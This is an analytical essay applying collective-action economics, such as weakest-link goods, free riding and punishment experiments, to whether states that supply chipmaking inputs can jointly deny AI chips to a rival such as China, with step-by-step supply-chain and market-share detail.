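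Members have less reason to free ride on a weakest-link good, because a farmer who neglects his stretch of wall can't shelter behind his neighbours'. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, analysed a weakest-link good with two members. Each matches the other's contribution up to a personal maximum, so the pair ends up at the lower of the two maxima. The best level lies between them, so the pair generally contributes too little unless the maxima are equal. With a best-shot good, only one member needs to contribute, and each would prefer that someone else did. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three versions in the laboratory. The results strongly confirmed the prediction that free riding is lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot goods.

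Denying AI chips to a state combines the two extremes. Where several states sell substitutes for the same input, denial is a weakest-link good, because the buyer goes to whichever seller restricts least. But a chip factory needs many inputs at once, and it stops if it can't get one of them. Across inputs, denial is therefore a best-shot good, and one well-enforced refusal is enough. Let r_i be the share of its possible sales that state i refuses, from 0 to 1. The denial of a complete set of inputs is then

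D = max over inputs of (min over sellers of r_i)

Suppose the Netherlands is the only seller of a machine the factory needs and refuses every sale, so r, the share of sales refused, is 1. South Korea refuses 30 per cent of memory sales and the United States refuses 90 per cent, so the minimum for memory is 0.3. The maximum across the two inputs is 1, so the factory can't open, even though memory is easy to get.

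A buyer can also do without its own factory by buying finished chips or sending its design to a foreign factory. Each route has its own D, and the buyer takes the easiest, so overall denial equals the lowest D. If the United States refuses only 40 per cent of finished chip sales, overall denial is at most 0.4, whatever the Netherlands does. This is why American sales of finished chips to China matter as much as Dutch sales of machines.

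### The five states again, with sales to lose

In the earlier example, any state could deny chips to the rival by paying the 30. Now suppose that all five states sell substitutes for one essential input, and that they can deny it to the rival only if each gives up its own sales. The gains are the same as in the uneven split.

| State | Gain from denial | Sales it gives up | Net gain if all five refuse |
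|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 20 | 25 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 62 | 38 |

State 4 would give up 12 to gain 10 by refusing to sell, so it sells. The rival then gets what it needs, and the other four sell too because refusing would gain them nothing. Denial fails, although it is worth 100 and costs 62. State 1's gain of 45 made the group privileged when state 1 could pay for everyone, but here it can only refuse its own sales. Its money helps only if it can change what state 4 does.

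If state 4's forgone sales were 8 instead of 12, every state would gain from a complete refusal and none could free ride. State 5, for instance, would gain 5 in sales if it alone sold, but lose 10 in safety. Refusal would still be only one of two stable outcomes, because a government that expects any of the others to sell does better to sell as well. The five would therefore need to reassure each other that they would refuse.

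If state 4 forgoes sales worth 12, state 1 could pay it a little more than 2 to refuse to sell. That may not be enough, because a state that sells alone can also take over sales that the others have given up, which is known as backfilling. The other four states give up sales worth 50. If state 4 captures half of these, it earns 37 by selling alone and needs a payment of 27 to make refusing worthwhile. State 1 has only 25 to spare, so states 2, 3 and 5 would have to contribute from their gains of 5 each. The required payment falls back to 2 if the others can credibly promise to resume their own sales as soon as state 4 sells.

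When only one state makes an input, no other producer has to join the refusal, but that state may still choose to sell. If state 2 is the only maker, it gives up 15 and gains 20 by refusing, so it refuses. State 4 would sell in the same position. Nothing ensures that the state able to block a step also gains enough to do so, since state 1 might gain the most from denial while state 4 owns the factory.

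When two states each make a different input that the rival can't do without, each can also prefer to leave the refusal to the other. For example, state 1 might keep 25 if it refuses to supply the rival and 45 if it leaves the refusal to state 2, while state 2 keeps 5 if it refuses and 20 if it leaves the refusal to state 1.

### Designing the chip

The designer of an AI chip first lays out billions of transistors with specialised software. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, three firms hold 74 per cent of the market for this software. Two of them, Synopsys and Cadence, are American. The third, Siemens EDA, began in the United States and has much of its staff there, but belongs to a German company.

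The paper measures concentration with an index that adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Design software scores 2,030, the lowest of the chip production steps the paper scores. But the index treats firms separately, and a government can give orders to all the firms on its territory. Counted by state, design software has close to a single source, the United States, which could probably cut off the best tools by itself unless Germany chose to defend Siemens. Software already installed in China might keep running for some time, though.

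Chip design is less of a barrier. Nvidia sells 86 per cent of AI accelerators, the processors that do the heavy calculation, and its main competitors are also American. The United States can therefore cut China off from most finished foreign accelerators by itself, apart from smuggled ones, but it can't stop Chinese firms from designing their own. Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that limited manufacturing capacity constrains China's attempt to replace Nvidia more immediately than design does. SMIC is China's largest contract chipmaker, and "7nm" is the label for a generation of chips that Taiwan began mass-producing in 2018.

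### Machines and materials

Lithography machines use light to print a chip's pattern onto a silicon wafer. Kwang and Lee explain the main types in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The more advanced immersion versions put a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer to focus the light better. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which prints finer patterns in fewer steps and so leaves fewer chances for error.

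The Netherlands can deny EUV machines alone because the Dutch company ASML is their only maker, which is the clearest case of a single source in the chain. ASML also makes most DUV machines, but the Japanese company Nikon makes immersion models too, so both governments have to refuse to deny DUV. DUV can partly replace EUV because a factory can print a fine pattern by exposing the same layer several times, so a state that blocks only EUV leaves a slower and more expensive way to make advanced chips.

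After each exposure, etching tools cut the pattern into the wafer and deposition tools add thin films. A factory repeats the cycle for every layer. The largest suppliers of these tools are Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. *Artificial Intelligence* puts the five largest makers of chipmaking equipment, including ASML, at 70 per cent of the market. To block this step, the United States and Japan would both have to refuse to sell their tools. These tools matter more to a factory without EUV, which needs more exposures and therefore more etching and deposition.

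*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) ranks Japan first in both wafers and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern. It also reports that five firms make about 90 per cent of wafers, with the leading producers in Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea. Wafers are therefore a weakest-link input, and one of the states that would have to join a restriction, Germany, is not among the five producer states. Japan comes much closer to being the only source of EUV photoresists, but a state without EUV machines has no use for them.

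### Making, stacking and joining

A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan's TSMC took a record 72.5 per cent of the world foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The next largest were South Korea's Samsung with 5.9 per cent, China's SMIC with 5.4, Taiwan's UMC with 3.9 and the American company GlobalFoundries with 3.2, according to the Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

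Those shares cover every kind of chip, including the cheap ones in cars and washing machines. For the most advanced processors, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with notes, puts TSMC's share at around 90 per cent. Samsung and the American company Intel can also make advanced processors. Strictly speaking, then, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would all have to refuse to supply a customer to block its access to advanced processors.

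How much the other 10 per cent matters depends on whether Samsung and Intel have room to grow. Olson made an exception for a holdout that can't expand much, which fits advanced chipmaking in 2026 fairly well, since a new factory takes years to build. TSMC's most advanced production lines were fully booked, according to the Tribune's report. A fully booked foundry would have to turn away another customer to accept a forbidden order, and it loses very little by refusing because somebody else will buy the capacity. In the example, state 4 would join the other four if it could sell most of its 12 elsewhere. A shortage therefore reduces what producers lose by refusing sales, and the temptation to sell should return once supply catches up.

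An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed close to the processor so that data reach it quickly. Three companies make nearly all of it. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives estimated revenue shares for the second quarter of 2026 of 50 per cent for SK hynix and 33 per cent for Samsung, both South Korean, and 18 per cent for the American company Micron. The shares add up to 101 because of rounding.

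Samsung may already have overtaken SK hynix as the leading seller of HBM. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권 2026) reports an estimate by the broker Bernstein, based on South Korean export statistics, that Samsung's HBM sales in the third quarter were $8.7 billion, against $7.6 billion for SK hynix. Which company leads hardly affects the question of denial, because both answer to the government in Seoul. Their combined share was 79 per cent in the first quarter and 83 per cent in the second, and the bank UBS expects 80 per cent next year, measured by memory capacity shipped instead of revenue. HBM is a weakest-link input, so denial requires both South Korea and the United States to refuse supply. If Washington refuses, the outcome depends on South Korea.

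Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory into one unit. TSMC does about 90 per cent of it with a method called CoWoS, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, finds no alternative at a comparable scale or success rate. The most powerful accelerators therefore depend almost entirely on one company for packaging. It is less clear that Taiwan could stop others from packaging less powerful ones, since Chinese firms already sell their own accelerators. Many companies, including Chinese ones, can do the final step of building the packaged chips into servers, so no small group could block it.

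| Step | Main suppliers | States that have to refuse | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators | Nvidia and other American designers | United States | How far Chinese accelerators can replace them |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, perhaps Germany | How long installed copies remain useful |
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands | How far repeated DUV exposures make up for them |
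| DUV machines | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands and Japan | Whether new Chinese machines can do the job |
| Etching and deposition tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States and Japan | How quickly Chinese toolmakers are catching up |
| Wafers | Five firms with about 90 per cent | Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Germany | Whether Chinese makers can fill the gap |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel | Taiwan, in practice; also South Korea and the United States if they have spare capacity | How much TSMC's rivals could expand |
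| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea and the United States | How far behind Chinese memory is |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Whether simpler packaging is good enough |
| Server assembly | Many firms in many countries | No small group could block it | Little |

Some entries in the table would change if one state could control what companies in another state sell. The United States claims this power under its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Since nearly every advanced chip factory uses American software or tools, the rule could in principle let the United States block most of the steps in the table alone. *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park 2026) doubts that this works in practice, arguing that the United States can't slow China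 much without the cooperation of the allies that make memory chips and chipmaking equipment, namely Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Washington can use the rule to threaten an unwilling ally, but carrying out the threat would have drawbacks for the United States too.

Many of the disputes in the last column are about substitutes that do part of the job, and the strict weakest-link rule understates denial in those cases. Hirshleifer's correction also covers them, by ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and giving the smallest the most weight. Suppose Dutch refusal of DUV machines is complete, at 100, and Japanese refusal is only 20. Under the weakest-link rule, denial is 20. If the Japanese machines can't do every job and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, denial is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 36, so Dutch refusal beyond the Japanese level still has some effect.

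Economists call these weaker-link goods. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) shows that they lead to a single stable outcome, so members' expectations do not decide the result as they do in the strict case. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) adds that countries can set up self-enforcing arrangements for such goods that leave them better off than if each only responded to what the others were doing. This is encouraging for steps where the sellers are imperfect substitutes, such as DUV lithography, but the proof assumes identical countries, and these five differ greatly.

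### What China can make for itself

The table treats the five states and a few others as the only sellers. But China, the most likely target of a restriction, is also a producer, and its government has spent heavily to replace every foreign input. At each step where it succeeds, other states can no longer block China by refusing to sell.

China has already bought a large stock of DUV machines. Hindustan Times (2026) reports that Chinese firms accounted for about 15 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 per cent in 2024, and cites an estimate that Chinese factories own at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. SMIC uses some of them to make AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950. Industry insiders reckon that only about 40 per cent of the chips on each wafer work, against a usual 80 per cent. SMIC therefore needs about twice as many wafers to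 make the same number of working chips, and each wafer also needs additional exposures.

The quality gap is also large. SMIC's most advanced process made the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor released in late 2025. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee 2026) reports that a teardown found more tightly packed transistors than before, but much lower efficiency than foreign rivals achieve. Kwang and Lee cite the research firm SemiAnalysis, which compared the Pro version's performance to that of a three-year-old top-end Android phone. David Dai of Bernstein told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have.

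SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces 7nm-class processors, and it ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026). Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said it couldn't fully meet demand. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) puts the production capacity of Chinese companies like Huawei at 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and forecasts 2.2 per cent for 2027. Chinese output can grow while this share falls, because Nvidia is growing faster.

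The shortage also limits China's ability to supply other countries. If the five producers cut off a third country, China would be the obvious alternative supplier. A Russian trade-press report, *Huawei не способна удовлетворить спрос даже внутри Китая* (2026), says that Huawei has dropped plans to sell its new AI chips widely abroad because SMIC can't make enough even for Chinese customers, and now supplies only a few selected foreign buyers. For now, China could replace little of the lost supply. It might still supply a few favoured customers for political reasons, which would be enough to undo a restriction on a small country.

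Chinese producers are further behind in memory. China's ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) had 9 per cent of world sales of DRAM, the ordinary working memory from which HBM is built, in the third quarter of 2026. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Counterpoint that CXMT's share could fall as South Korean companies deliver more fourth-generation HBM. According to the paper on Nvidia's processors, Chinese producers were making second-generation HBM at the start of 2026, planned to ship the third generation that year and are catching up rapidly. But Samsung began shipping the fourth generation in February, so even if the Chinese producers kept to their plan, they were still a generation behind in a part that accelerators need to run at full speed.

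Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. The figure covers tools for both older and newer kinds of chip, so it probably overstates how far a factory making AI processors could manage without foreign equipment.

*China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July 2026 that China had begun to produce its own immersion DUV machines and was moving towards limited commercial use. If they work at scale, the Netherlands and Japan together can no longer deny China DUV machines, but that is not yet certain. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) that China had announced a DUV machine several years ago and that he had yet to hear of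 anyone using it in mass production. By contrast, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Global Times, 2026), from a Chinese state-run newspaper, quotes the toolmaker Shanghai Micro Electronics as saying that several of its machines have run for long periods on mass-production lines and processed more than 10 million wafers. That claim comes from the company that sells the machines, and it concerns dry machines, which are less advanced than immersion models.

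Work on EUV is at an earlier stage. An EUV machine makes its light by firing a powerful laser at tiny droplets of tin and collecting the flash with mirrors. Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, displayed a prototype light source in autumn 2026 without switching it on. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* gives its output as just over 15 watts. Sources for an early generation of ASML machines delivered 125 to 150 watts, still far too little for mass production. Langdao also seems to measure the power where the light starts, while ASML measures it after the mirrors have collected it, which would make the real gap larger.

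A second firm, EUVIC Optics, has raised about $7 million to develop its own prototype light source, according to the Russian trade-press report *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). The prototype uses solid-state lasers instead of the carbon dioxide lasers common in the industry, and wider tin nozzles that clog less often. The firm's founder says the prototype is already good enough to check chips for defects and to develop photoresists. Those uses could help China build the skills it needs, but a complete machine also needs mirrors, moving stages and controls that work together with extreme precision, and neither company claims to have one.

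### Why servicing matters

If a state stops selling DUV machines, China still has the 340 it already owns. The main difference between denying chips and denying the means to make them is that chips wear out or become outdated, while a factory can go on making new ones for many years, as the notes to *An International Agreement* point out. *An International Agreement* emphasizes the risk that a country will join, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw.

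Servicing gives the seller some control over a lithography machine after the sale. The machine needs regular maintenance, replacement parts and software updates, and ASML knows its own machines best. Withholding service would gradually reduce the output of ASML machines already in Chinese factories. The Netherlands needs Japan's cooperation to block sales of new DUV machines, but it depends on Japan much less to block parts and expertise for ASML's machines, because Nikon's engineers can't easily service them.

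The Netherlands may lose this power if it makes full use of it. A lithography specialist quoted by Hindustan Times under the pseudonym Lithos Graphein expects that if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, they would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to make lithography equipment. Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. China would lose output for a time but might gain a competitor to ASML. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress in December 2026, would bar toolmakers from supplying or servicing certain equipment in China, including most DUV machines.

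Lost sales also weaken the seller. China provided 19 per cent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and a larger share of Applied Materials' and Tokyo Electron's. Hindustan Times argues that this income helps pay for the research that keeps these companies ahead of their Chinese rivals, so losing it could end the chokepoint sooner. The argument is convincing for Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials but less so for ASML's EUV machines, because China has bought none and ASML's lead remains very large.

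### How long the chokepoints may last

EUV looks like the most durable chokepoint, but forecasts for it also differ the most. Langdao Silex promises to commercialise its light source in three to five years, while the experts whom Jo interviewed doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. The forecasts differ partly because a commercial light source is a much smaller achievement than a machine that prints chips in volume. Ahn suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University thinks state-funded projects also need to show results. American and Dutch companies that lobby against controls have reasons to play up Chinese progress, and supporters of controls have reasons to play it down.

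The slower estimate, sometime in the 2030s, seems more likely than 2029, given ASML's own history. ASML's machines had light sources of roughly 11 watts in 2012, and chipmakers began mass production with EUV only in 2018 and 2019, even with help from the world's best suppliers. China knows that the method works, and it may attract people who have done it before. But it is starting with a prototype that nobody outside the company developing it has seen running.

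Control over DUV is likely to be lost first. Chinese immersion machines are already in production, and the main question over the next few years is whether they can run reliably for months at a time in a busy factory. A crude extrapolation of Bernstein's figures, at about three percentage points a year, would bring local suppliers' share of all Chinese tool purchases to half in the early to mid 2030s. The most difficult tools, which AI processors need, would probably come last. Memory is harder to predict. CXMT could close a one-generation gap within a few years, but its competitors bring out a new generation every couple of years.

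Some Chinese commentators expect a shorter wait for everything. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology institute in Beijing, told Global Times that the gap with the international frontier "is no longer wide", and other observers in the same article expected much larger breakthroughs within three years. As support, the newspaper cites SMIC's record third-quarter revenue and a net profit more than twice that of a year earlier. These results are weak evidence of progress in AI processors, because Zhao said that the second-quarter surge in demand at SMIC came mostly from other chips that AI data centres need, such as those that manage power. Higher prices and a captive market can also raise profits without any technical progress.

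China can progress rapidly while its share of a booming foundry market falls, so its market share is weaker evidence against Xiang than it seems. 聯合新聞網's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026), from a Taiwanese news site, reports that China's three largest foundries together held 8.5 per cent of the world market in the second quarter of 2026, down from a peak of about 9.7 per cent in 2022. TSMC alone took almost four-fifths of the growth in the ten largest foundries' revenue that quarter. Whether denial works depends on how many good chips China can make for its own purposes, and that number is rising.

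Analysts outside China also disagree. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) contrasts one who considers China "generations behind" in areas such as EUV with another who finds its chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. They may be judging different things, since a chip's design can match a Western one on paper while the factory makes too few of them. Evidence from SMIC suggests that this is roughly China's situation. The paper concludes that enforcement through chips can work only until advanced manufacturing spreads.

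Governments can influence how long controls on chipmaking equipment keep working, but there is no agreement about how. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends strict controls, and would let the equipment spread only to countries likely to accept a future system of inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a formal model of export controls that favors a middle course, because very strict controls push the rival to innovate faster and very loose ones allow steady evasion. The two recommendations conflict most over DUV lithography machines. Each one that the Netherlands or Japan withholds slows Chinese factories now, but also gives a Chinese toolmaker another customer. The case for withholding EUV machines is clearer. China has had a strong reason to build its own since 2019, when the Dutch barred ASML from selling it one, and a sale now would give it a machine it has so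 far failed to make.

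## Who pays to punish a member that sells?

State 4 would give up sales worth 12 to gain 10 from denial, so it sells unless someone gives it a reason not to. If the other four can credibly promise to resume their own sales as soon as it defects, a penalty worth a little more than 2 is enough to deter it. Any of the four could threaten this penalty, but imposing it also has a cost, usually in lost trade, and all four are safer once state 4 stops selling, whichever of them imposed it. Punishing state 4 is therefore a collective good too, and each of the four may leave the job to another. Social scientists call this second-order free riding.

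### Rewards, penalties and the bill for them

How much a group must spend on incentives depends on whether it rewards members who contribute or punishes those who don't. Oliver (1980) showed in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action* that rewards work well when a group needs only a few contributors. Each extra contributor is one more person to reward, so groups that use rewards tend to become smaller and more select, unless one reward can serve any number of people. Penalties suit a group that needs everyone to contribute, because if everyone believes the threat, the group doesn't have to punish anyone. But groups often apply penalties unevenly and in cycles, and the resulting hostility can destroy the cooperation that the penalties were meant to protect.

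Denying a buyer an input that several states sell requires every seller to refuse, which favours penalties over rewards. If state 1 pays state 4 a reward of 3 a year to refuse, states 2, 3 and 5 soon have reason to seem reluctant to refuse too, and paying all four would cost 12 a year. Oliver also tested penalties in a laboratory game in which several weak players could either compete for an alliance with a strong player or all unite against it. According to her *Research* page, the weak players united in 20 per cent of cases without a penalty system and in 62 per cent with one.

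In 1986 the Japanese social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi tested whether people would voluntarily pay for a system of punishment. He let 48 groups of four pay into a fund that penalised the member who contributed least to the common good, and people did pay. Yamagishi argued that people who understand that goodwill won't last will support a system that makes others contribute, even if they don't trust others enough to contribute without it.

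Computer simulations by the American political scientist Robert Axelrod, also from 1986, were less encouraging. Players in groups of 20 could cheat, and could punish cheats they saw. A cheat gained 3 points and every other player lost 1, while punishing took 9 points from the cheat and 2 from the punisher. The more successful players had more successors in the next round. Punishing tended to die out, because players who didn't punish avoided losing the 2 points, and then cheating spread. Axelrod next let players punish anyone who had seen cheating and done nothing, and cheating became rare in all five of his runs. José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt the model in 2005 and found that running it for longer or changing a few arbitrary settings could reverse this result.

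Among chip producers, Axelrod's solution would require one state to penalise another for failing to penalise a third that sold restricted chips. Imposing that penalty would also burden the state that did it, so each state would still have a reason to leave the punishing to others, unless one gained enough from punishing to do it anyway.

The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn argued in 1989 that a group whose members fail to contribute may still punish. Pressing others to contribute can be much less burdensome than contributing, so a member that gives nothing may still find it worthwhile to press the rest. Heckathorn called this hypocritical cooperation. It can help when contributions add up, but not with a weakest-link good such as the denial of a shared input, because a government that sells while urging others to refuse has already supplied the buyer.

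### When one state can afford to punish alone

Suppose keeping state 4 from selling costs 8 a year, for investigators, court cases and the occasional tariff. Together, the other four states net 40 a year from denial, so enforcement costs a fifth of what they gain. State 1 receives five-eighths of that gain, and states 2, 3 and 5 receive an eighth each. By Olson's condition, F_i > C / V_g, only state 1 has reason to pay for all the enforcement itself.

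| State | Net gain from denial | Net gain if it pays the 8 itself | Net gain if state 1 pays the 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| 2 | 5 | −3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | −3 | 5 |
| 4 | −2 | (the state under threat) | −2 |
| 5 | 5 | −3 | 5 |

State 1 could not supply the denial alone, but it can penalise state 4 by itself and can afford to spend up to 25 a year on it. A group can therefore be privileged in punishing a seller without being privileged in supplying the denial. If enforcement cost only 4, states 2, 3 and 5 could each afford it too, but would still prefer to leave it to state 1. If state 1 stopped, any two of the smaller states could split the cost of 8 and each still gain 1, but the smaller states would have to agree on which two.

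Penalties have a second advantage if state 4 can take over half of the others' sales. State 4 would then need a payment of 27, which state 1 can't afford. A penalty of 27 may cost state 1 much less, if state 4 depends more on trade between the two than state 1 does.

State 4 must also believe the threat. Suppose it sells anyway, and state 1 can bring it back into line from next year on by imposing a tariff for one year, at a cost to itself of 20. The tariff can't rescue this year's denial, so state 1 has to weigh the 20 against a gain of 25 in every later year. With δ again standing for the value today of next year's gains, the tariff is worthwhile when

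25δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 20, that is, when δ ≥ 0.44

State 2 would gain only 5 a year, so it would impose the same tariff only if δ were at least 0.8. A state with a large stake can therefore make threats that would not be believable from a state with a smaller one, even if its government is rather short-sighted.

Laboratory evidence supports the idea that groups leave punishment to the member best placed to do it. In the experiment in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, some groups had one member who could punish more cheaply than the rest. That member punished defectors far more often than the others, without discussion of who should. When punished defectors lost money, these groups also deterred defection better than groups in which everyone paid the same to punish.

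The members in that experiment differed in what it cost them to punish, whereas states 1 and 4 differ in how much they gain from the denial itself. Under state 1's threat, state 4 refuses to sell and ends up 2 worse off than if the controls had never existed, as happens under a coercive hegemon, while state 1 gains 25. State 4 may consider that unfair and resist.

### What happened when privileged groups could punish

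The economists Reuben and Riedl (2007), in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, tested how such groups behave. They recruited 81 people at the University of Amsterdam, about half of them economics students, and put them in groups of three that stayed together for ten rounds. In each round everyone received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a common project. A member's earnings were

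20 − c_i + α_i × (total contributions)

where c_i is the member's own contribution and α_i is what the member gets back for each token that anyone contributes. In equal groups α was 0.5 for everyone. Each token was then worth 1.5 to the group but only 0.5 to the person who gave it up, so a selfish member would contribute nothing. In privileged groups one randomly chosen member had an α of 1.5 and earned more by contributing, whatever the others did. The other two members still had an α of 0.5.

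In half of the conditions, members could assign each other up to ten punishment points after seeing what everyone had contributed. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. Nobody learned who had punished them.

| Average per round | Equal groups, no punishment | Equal groups, punishment | Privileged groups, no punishment | Privileged groups, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's total contribution, out of 60 | 12.63 | 47.19 | 26.04 | 37.08 |
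| Contribution of each low-benefit member, out of 20 | 4.21 | 15.73 | 4.50 | 9.32 |
| Contribution of the high-benefit member, out of 20 | none in group | none in group | 17.03 | 18.43 |
| Earnings of each low-benefit member | 22.10 | 23.67 | 28.51 | 24.18 |
| Earnings of the high-benefit member | none in group | none in group | 42.01 | 52.38 |

Olson's prediction held without punishment. Privileged groups contributed about twice as much as equal ones, and the high-benefit member gave about two-thirds of the total in those groups. That member still held some back, even though this lowered its own earnings. It contributed less after rounds in which the other two had given little, apparently to discipline them. This pattern disappeared when members could punish each other directly.

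Punishment almost quadrupled contributions in equal groups and raised them by less than half in privileged ones. All three members gave everything in 35.5 per cent of rounds in equal groups but in only 6.7 per cent in privileged groups. With just six groups of each type, the gap in total contributions, 47 in equal groups against 37 in privileged ones, could be chance (p = 0.12). The experiment is therefore good evidence that privileged groups lose their lead once they can punish, but not proof that they do worse than equal groups. There is firmer evidence that ordinary members gave less when their group included a high-benefit member, 9.32 against 15.73 (p = 0.033), although their own incentives were identical.

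Members of privileged groups lost about as many tokens to punishment as members of equal groups, 3.72 a round against 3.23. High-benefit members, if anything, punished more than the others, assigning 0.84 points per target against 0.51. But their punishments depended little on how much the target had contributed, except that they punished less when everyone gave everything. Low-benefit members punished people who gave less than they did. They also punished the high-benefit member simply for being one, especially in the early rounds, although that member almost always gave the most.

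After being punished, a member who had contributed nothing raised its contribution about twice as much in an equal group as in a privileged one. At contributions of 14 tokens or more, punishment made no significant difference in either type of group. Olson's "exploitation" of the great by the small disappeared, and the small bore most of the cost. High-benefit members gained when punishment was possible, whereas low-benefit members earned significantly less than when nobody could punish.

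According to *Discriminatory punishment undermines the enforcement of group cooperation*, punishing free riders works partly by making free riding less profitable and partly by signalling what behaviour the group expects. When high-benefit members punished people who gave a lot almost as readily as those who gave little, their fines could do neither well.

### Whether unequal gains or unequal abilities cause the trouble

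The payoffs help explain the reaction of the low-benefit members. Reuben and Riedl calculated beforehand that if the high-benefit member contributes its 20 tokens and the other two contribute nothing, all three earn 30. If all three contribute everything, the low-benefit members still earn 30 each, but the high-benefit member earns 90. The punishment therefore pushes them towards an outcome that triples the high-benefit member's earnings and leaves their own unchanged.

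Kolle (2014), in *Heterogeneity and Cooperation*, distinguished two ways a member can differ from the others. In some groups of three, one member valued the good more, earning 1.5 from each token contributed while the others earned 0.5, as in the Amsterdam experiment. In other groups, all members valued the good equally, but each token from one member earned everyone 1.5, three times as much as a token from the others. Both types of group were privileged, since the special member earned 1.5 from each token it gave. The groups played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it.

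| Who contributes all 20 tokens | One member values the good more: others earn / special member earns | One member supplies more per token: others earn / special member earns |
|---|---|---|
| Only the special member | 30 / 30 | 50 / 30 |
| All three | 30 / 90 | 50 / 50 |

In both cases the ordinary members earn the same whether both free ride or both contribute. But when one member is more productive, full cooperation makes everyone equal, and the member who would otherwise carry the group alone has a fair complaint. When one member values the good more, full cooperation makes the group very unequal. Compared with groups of equals, unequal valuations reduced cooperation and made punishment less effective, while unequal abilities raised contributions. In *Heterogeneity and Cooperation in Privileged Groups*, Kolle (2012) attributed this difference to how one member's contribution changes the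 others' earnings. His result qualifies Reuben and Riedl's conclusion, because a privileged group can keep its advantage if its special member is better at supplying the good rather than merely valuing it more.

Among chip producers, the state that most wants denial may not be the one most able to supply it. If the United States wants denial more than its partners do, its pressure on them resembles the case that went badly in the laboratory. The Netherlands is most able to supply denial because it alone can withhold EUV machines, but it may not want denial more than the others do.

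Mismatches of this sort also did badly in a larger experiment, reported in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026), with more than 1,600 participants across 16 versions of the game. The experiment varied how much each player had available to give and how productive each player's contributions were. In two-player games where each extra contribution helped, players gave about 70 per cent of what they had when the richer player was also more productive, and about 55 per cent when the richer player was less productive. When the group needed to reach a threshold to get anything, unequal wealth lowered total earnings however productive the players were, partly because players had different ideas of a fair split. Denial that fails if any one seller defects is closer to the threshold game. None of these games included punishment, so they don't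 show whether a strong member could have settled the disagreement by punishing others.

Reuben and Riedl blamed conflicting ideas of fairness, and in a later survey they found that people outside the game hold clear but incompatible views about who should contribute what. Otten, Buskens and colleagues (2020) tested this explanation in *Heterogeneous groups cooperate in public good problems despite normative disagreements*. They asked 192 people how much each member of an unequal group ought to contribute. About a fifth wanted everyone to contribute everything, and about a fifth wanted contributions that would equalise earnings. They then formed some groups whose members agreed and others whose members disagreed, without telling them. Both kinds of group contributed about two-thirds of their tokens, so disagreement did not visibly reduce contributions.

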